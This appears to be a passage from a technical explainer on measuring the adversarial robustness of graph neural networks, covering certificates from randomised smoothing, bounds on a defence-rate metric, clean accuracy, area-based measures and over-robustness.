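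*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) provides certificates for any graph neural network, and tests them with a GCN on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. It uses randomised smoothing, in which the defender makes many random copies of the graph and predicts the class that the network outputs most often across them. Each copy is made by flipping each pair of nodes with probability $\beta$, which means adding an edge if the pair has none and removing it otherwise.

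Suppose the network is correct on a share $p$ of the copies, and an attacker then flips one pair. Before the attack, that pair has its original state in a share $1-\beta$ of the copies, and afterwards in only a share $\beta$. In the worst case, the correct predictions are concentrated in the copies that have become rarer. If $p$ is at least $1-\beta$, the network is still correct on a share of at least

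$$p' = \beta + \bigl(p - (1-\beta)\bigr)\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$, this is about 0.77. The correct class still has a majority, so no single edit can change the prediction.

Real graphs are sparse, so flipping every node pair with the same probability mostly adds edges. Flipping 30% of the pairs in Cora would add about 1.1 million edges to the existing 5,429, and no classifier could perform well on the resulting graph. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) solves this by using different probabilities for adding and deleting edges.

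The simplest case only deletes edges, each with probability $q$. If an attacker adds $\Delta$ edges, the random deletion removes all of them with probability $q^{\Delta}$, and the copy then looks just like one made from the clean graph. The correct class keeps its majority if

$$p \, q^{\Delta} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.95$, the left side is 0.61 for two added edges and 0.49 for three. Additions are the attacker's best option at these values, so the certificate covers any two edits. However, the network has to classify each node with only a fifth of the edges. The defender also estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original GCN.

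These calculations assume fixed weights, so they cover evasion but not poisoning. Against poisoning, a defender can sort all pairs of nodes into 50 groups by a fixed rule, train one classifier on the edges in each group, and let the 50 classifiers vote. One edit changes the edges of only one classifier, so it can shrink the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the correct class wins by 31 votes to 12, with the rest going to other classes, the prediction survives any nine edits. But each classifier trains on only about 109 of Cora's edges, which is close to training without the graph.

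### A guaranteed minimum for the ADR

Let $u_D$ be the share of targets without a certificate on the defended classifier, and $a_0$ the measured success rate on the undefended baseline. The first can't be lower than the true vulnerable share, and the second can't be higher:

$$r_D \leq u_D, \qquad r_0 \geq a_0$$

Replacing $r_D$ with something larger and $r_0$ with something smaller can only lower the score. As long as $a_0$ is above zero, it follows that

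$$\operatorname{ADR}_{\text{true}} = 1 - \frac{r_D}{r_0} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{u_D}{a_0}$$

This holds only if both figures refer to the same targets, budget and permitted edits, and both classifiers classify the targets correctly before the attack. The certificate and the attack must also cover the same type of attack, either evasion or poisoning.

For the undefended GCN on Cora, the strongest one-edge evasion attack in the 2026 benchmark succeeds on 32.13% of targets. Suppose a defender could certify 80% of the same targets against one edit (an invented figure). The true ADR would then be at least

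$$1 - \frac{20}{32.13} \approx 38\%$$

however clever the attacker is. The next table repeats the calculation for other invented shares. It also includes a budget of five edges, for which Nettack's success rate of 63.73% serves as the baseline.

| Share of targets certified | Minimum ADR, one edge | Minimum ADR, five edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −24% | 37% |
| 70% | 7% | 53% |
| 80% | 38% | 69% |
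| 90% | 69% | 84% |

With one edge, the defender must certify more than 68% of the targets for the guaranteed minimum to rise above zero. With five edges, the threshold falls to 37% because the baseline is much weaker. But certifying a node against five edits is much harder, so a real defence would move to a lower row as the budget grows. A stronger attack on the baseline raises the guaranteed minimum even if the defence doesn't change.

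The guarantee applies to the targets in the test. For a claim about other nodes, the evaluator should use the lower end of the confidence interval for $a_0$ and the upper end for $u_D$.

By the same reasoning, the true ADR is at most $1 - a_D/u_0$, where $a_D$ is the measured success rate on the defended classifier and $u_0$ is the uncertified share for the baseline. When each model faces its strongest attack on Cora, the success rate is 32.13% for the baseline and 8.40% with GNNGuard, a measured ADR of 74%. Without certificates, both uncertified shares are 100%, so even if both success rates came from the same targets, they would guarantee only that the true ADR lies between −211% and 92%.

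## When a high score does not mean a better classifier

The average defence rate (ADR) compares how often attacks succeed with and without the defence, counting only nodes that the classifier got right before the attack. A defended classifier can therefore have a good ADR and still misclassify more nodes than the undefended baseline. For example, a classifier that ignores the graph can score 100%, because changing the graph does not affect its predictions.

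### Clean accuracy

Suppose an attacker targets each of 1,000 test nodes in turn:

| | Baseline | Defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before the attack | 820 | 650 |
| Correct predictions that the attack flips | 410 (50%) | 260 (40%) |
| Correct before and after | 410 | 390 |

The ADR is (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, yet the defended classifier gets 170 fewer nodes right before the attack and 20 fewer after it. (The damage prevention ratio, which includes errors from before the attack, would be about −5%.)

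Let $a_0$ and $a_D$ be the clean accuracies of the baseline and the defended classifier. If attacks never correct a wrong prediction, the defence leaves more nodes correct after the attack only if

$$a_D\,(1 - \operatorname{ASR}_D) > a_0\,(1 - \operatorname{ASR}_0)$$

In the example, the defended classifier would have to get at least 684 nodes right before the attack. This condition assumes that the attacker targets every node. Clean accuracy matters more when attacks are rarer. If the attacker targets only one node in a hundred, the baseline gets about 816 nodes right and the defended classifier about 647.

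Chen and colleagues call the clean accuracy of Target-AT and smoothing distillation "poor" on Cora and Citeseer, although they also write that distillation has only "a little negative effect". The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the attack. If the undefended GCN had a clean accuracy of 80% on Cora, and the average attack success rates over the three graphs applied there, Target-AT would do better than the undefended GCN against FGA with any clean accuracy above 32%. Against Nettack it would need more than 71%, so losing 9 points would cancel the benefit.

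### Classifiers that ignore the edges

A classifier that uses only each node's own features gives the same predictions however many edges the attacker changes at test time. No attack on edges succeeds, so its ADR is 100%. A classifier that assigns every node to the same class also scores 100%, even if the attacker can change features too.

GNNGuard behaved much like this on the heterophilous graph Chameleon. With one edge changed after training, the seven attacks in the 2026 benchmark succeeded on 3% to 62% of targets against the undefended GCN. Against GNNGuard, every attack had a 0.00% success rate at every budget from one to five edges, for both evasion and poisoning. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard had deleted all the edges in the graph, though in one passage of their appendix they say nearly all. They call it "notably fragile" on heterophilous graphs, even though its ADR on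 Chameleon would be 100%.

They are less consistent about other defences with low attack success rates. They name RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs because it reduces most success rates to about 2%. But in the appendix they treat low rates as a sign of failure. They write that GRAND deteriorates because its average rate for evasion falls from 19.05% on homophilous graphs to 3.33% on heterophilous ones, and that RUNG becomes unstable because its rate falls from 18.63% to 1.47%. A low rate could mean that the classifier resists harmful edits or that it hardly uses the edges. Comparing its clean accuracy with that of a model without edges would help distinguish these cases.

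GNNGuard's zeros also affect the benchmark's averages. Ngo and colleagues conclude that defences work better on heterophilous graphs, where single-edge attacks succeed 16.08% of the time on average, compared with 20.11% on homophilous graphs. These two figures match the published averages for each defence only if NoisyGNN is left out. Attacks on NoisyGNN succeed for 46% to 62% of targets in the heterophilous graphs. Including NoisyGNN and excluding GNNGuard's results on Chameleon gives averages of about 22.2% for heterophilous graphs and 20.5% for homophilous ones, which removes the apparent advantage.

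### The area above a graph-free model

The area-based measure that Mujkanovic and colleagues use for global attacks gives no credit for ignoring the graph. It compares the classifier's accuracy $c(b)$ under the strongest attack found at each budget $b$ with the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only the node features. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is the area between the two:

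$$\operatorname{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \bigl(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\bigr)\, db$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the classifier's accuracy falls to that of the MLP. Beyond this point, the defender would do better to discard the graph, so larger budgets don't count. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the result so that 0% corresponds to the MLP and 100% to perfect accuracy.

Take an MLP with 60% accuracy and two classifiers whose accuracy falls in a straight line as the attacker changes more edges:

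| Share of edges changed | GCN | Defended GCN | MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 82% | 69% | 60% |
| 5% | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| 10% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 15% | 52% | 60% | 60% |

The GCN reaches the MLP's accuracy when the attacker changes 11% of the edges, and the defended GCN reaches it at 15%. Both areas are triangles:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 22 \cdot 11 = 121 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9 \cdot 15 = 67.5$$

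With perfect accuracy up to a budget of 15%, the area would be 40 · 15 = 600, so the rescaled scores are about 20% for the GCN and 11% for the defended GCN. At a budget of 10%, the GCN loses 24% of its correct predictions and the defended GCN loses 9%, so the defence's ADR is roughly 64%. The defended GCN therefore looks better by ADR, even though the undefended GCN has the higher RAUC because it makes better use of the graph at small budgets.

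The RAUC has weaknesses too. A perfect classifier's accuracy never falls to the MLP's, so the rescaled score depends on where the evaluator ends the budget range. The MLP also needs careful tuning. If the evaluator's MLP has an accuracy of 60%, a better-tuned MLP with an accuracy of 62% would score 5% in this example without using any edges.

For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the area under the curve without subtracting the MLP's accuracy. Their attacks break almost every target within the largest budget, so the area measures how quickly the targets break as the budget grows. A classifier that ignores the edges would score very well on this measure, so targeted tests still need a separate comparison with an MLP.

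### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Some research on images has found that making a classifier more robust lowers its clean accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such trade-off for changes to edges. In their global attacks on Cora ML, the defences with higher clean accuracy also had a higher RAUC. They add that more powerful future defences might still show one.

This finding is weaker than it looks because the RAUC partly measures clean accuracy. Every curve starts at the classifier's clean accuracy, so a more accurate classifier has a larger area under its curve even if it loses accuracy just as fast. The tuning also held clean accuracy constant, which rules out some ways of giving up accuracy for robustness. The 2019 results for Target-AT suggest that a defence can give up accuracy to gain robustness against one attack.

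### When an edit changes the right answer

Every success rate so far depends on the assumption that the target's original class is still correct after the attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. People can look at an altered image and check that it still shows a cat, but they can't easily check a graph this way. A few edits may give a node with three edges entirely different neighbours.

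To find out when the right answer changes, Gosch and colleagues generate artificial graphs with known rules, using a contextual stochastic block model:

1. Give each of 1,000 nodes one of two classes at random.
2. Draw its 21 features from a bell-shaped distribution around the average for its class.
3. Connect each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

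These probabilities give each node, on average, as many same-class and different-class edges as in Cora. The parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two classes' average features, in standard deviations. A higher $K$ makes the class easier to tell from the features.

When the rules are known, we can calculate the most likely class for a new node. The Bayes classifier always picks this class, and no other classifier can be more accurate on average. If we ignore the features, each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by about 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. A node with three neighbours from class A and none from class B has odds of about 74 to 1 in favour of A. If an attacker connects it to four nodes from class B, the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of B.

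Gosch and colleagues connected each new node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed. The table gives the results in percent, next to the accuracy of the Bayes classifier with and without the edges.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and edges | Changed by 1 edge | Changed by 3 edges | Changed by as many edges as the degree | Changed by degree plus two |
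| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

With $K = 1$, Nettack's 2018 budget (the degree plus two) is enough to change the most likely class of nearly every node. If the same holds for real graphs, some of Nettack's successes in 2018 were cases where the classifier reasonably changed its prediction because the altered graph made another class more likely. This problem is much smaller in tests that change only one edge.

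An attacker could turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without failing Nettack's test on the degree distribution, by repeating one swap many times. The attacker takes one edge within class A and one within class B and exchanges an endpoint between them. This produces two edges between the classes without changing any node's degree.

### Over-robustness

Let $f$ be the classifier under test and $g$ a reference classifier that stands for the right answer, such as the Bayes classifier. Suppose both give the target the same class on the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of failure:

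- The altered graph is **adversarial** if $g$ keeps its prediction and $f$ changes.
- The altered graph is an **over-robust example** if $g$ changes its prediction and $f$ doesn't.

The ADR counts over-robustness as a success for the defence. Suppose an attack changes the baseline's predictions for 60 of 100 targets, but for 25 of them it also changes the right answer to match the new prediction. Only the other 35 are errors. A defence that keeps the original prediction on 30 of the 60 has an ADR of 50%. If those 30 include all 25 targets whose right answer changed, the defence has prevented only 5 of the 35 errors and added 25 new ones.

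To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edits a classifier withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They do this once with the original class as the right answer, which gives $R(f)$, and once counting only edits that leave the reference classifier's answer unchanged, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

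For example, if a classifier's prediction withstands five edits at a node with five edges, but the node's true most likely class changes with the fourth, only the first three edits count. Dividing three and five by the number of edges gives 0.6 and 1, so the over-robust share for this node is 1 − 0.6/1, or 40%.

With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the degree, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The other graph neural networks in the study were over-robust too. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the edges, lowered the GCN's share to 20.9%. An ordinary GCN doesn't use the known classes of a node's neighbours when it predicts that node's class, although they are strong evidence in these graphs. Label propagation didn't lower test accuracy, and it often improved resistance to adversarial edits as long as the edges were informative.

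The 30.3% comes from an attack designed to reveal over-robustness. It connects the target to nodes of the other class whose features are as similar to the target's as possible. These edges change the most likely class as effectively as any other edges between the classes, but they are less likely to change the GCN's prediction. Under Nettack, the over-robust share was 11.4%.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a single new node, robustness and accuracy need not conflict. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate possible. If it is also the reference, it can't disagree with the reference on any altered graph, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples. But a GCN may be unable to represent the Bayes classifier or learn it from limited data, so a real defence may still have to give up some accuracy.

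### How far this applies to real graphs

Over-robustness is hard to measure on a real graph, mainly because nobody knows the rules that generated the graph, so there is no Bayes classifier to use as a reference. Gosch and colleagues could only look for signs of it. On Cora-ML, the GCN's prediction for the median node with one edge stayed the same after more than ten new edges connected that node to nodes of the same wrong class. They suspect that the most resistant quarter of predictions are over-robust, but can't confirm it.

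A more basic objection is that the attack doesn't change a node's class, only which class the evidence supports. In the artificial graphs, each node gets its class before it gets any edges. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds five false citations to biology papers, so a defence that keeps the original prediction is right. The Bayes classifier gets this wrong because it assumes that the graph is genuine. If the defender knew that some edges were false, the best prediction would give all edges less weight.

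On the other hand, a classifier can't distinguish the altered paper from a real biology paper with the same features and citations. If it keeps the altered paper in its original class, it will misclassify the real one. In some applications the class does change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account and tries to avoid detection. A classifier that keeps labelling that account honest makes the mistake the attacker wants. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the classes mean in the application before counting an unchanged prediction as a success.

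Over-robustness may matter less for ranking defences than for measuring them. In the artificial graphs, rankings based on the original classes agreed with those based on the Bayes classifier when the attack was strong, but could differ considerably when it was weak. This is another reason to prefer adaptive attacks.

LR-BCD's local budgets, usually half of a node's degree, limit the problem. In the artificial graphs, if all of a node's neighbours share its class and its features favour neither class, that many edits can't change its most likely class. A node with neighbours in both classes has less protection. The 2026 benchmark has no such limit, and its largest budget of five edges exceeds the degree of many nodes in Cora.

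### What to report beside the ADR

- **Both attack success rates**, with the number of targets, a confidence interval and the formula used for the ADR.
- **Clean accuracy** of both classifiers on all test nodes, and the number of nodes each gets right both before and after the attack.
- **The accuracy of a graph-free model**, tuned as carefully as the other two.
- **Accuracy at every budget tested**, with the area above the graph-free model for global attacks.
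- **The share of edges that the defence deletes** on the clean graph, if it deletes any.
- **The budget relative to each target's degree**, with separate results for targets whose whole neighbourhood the attacker could replace.
- **What counts as the right answer after an edit**, and why the original class should still apply.
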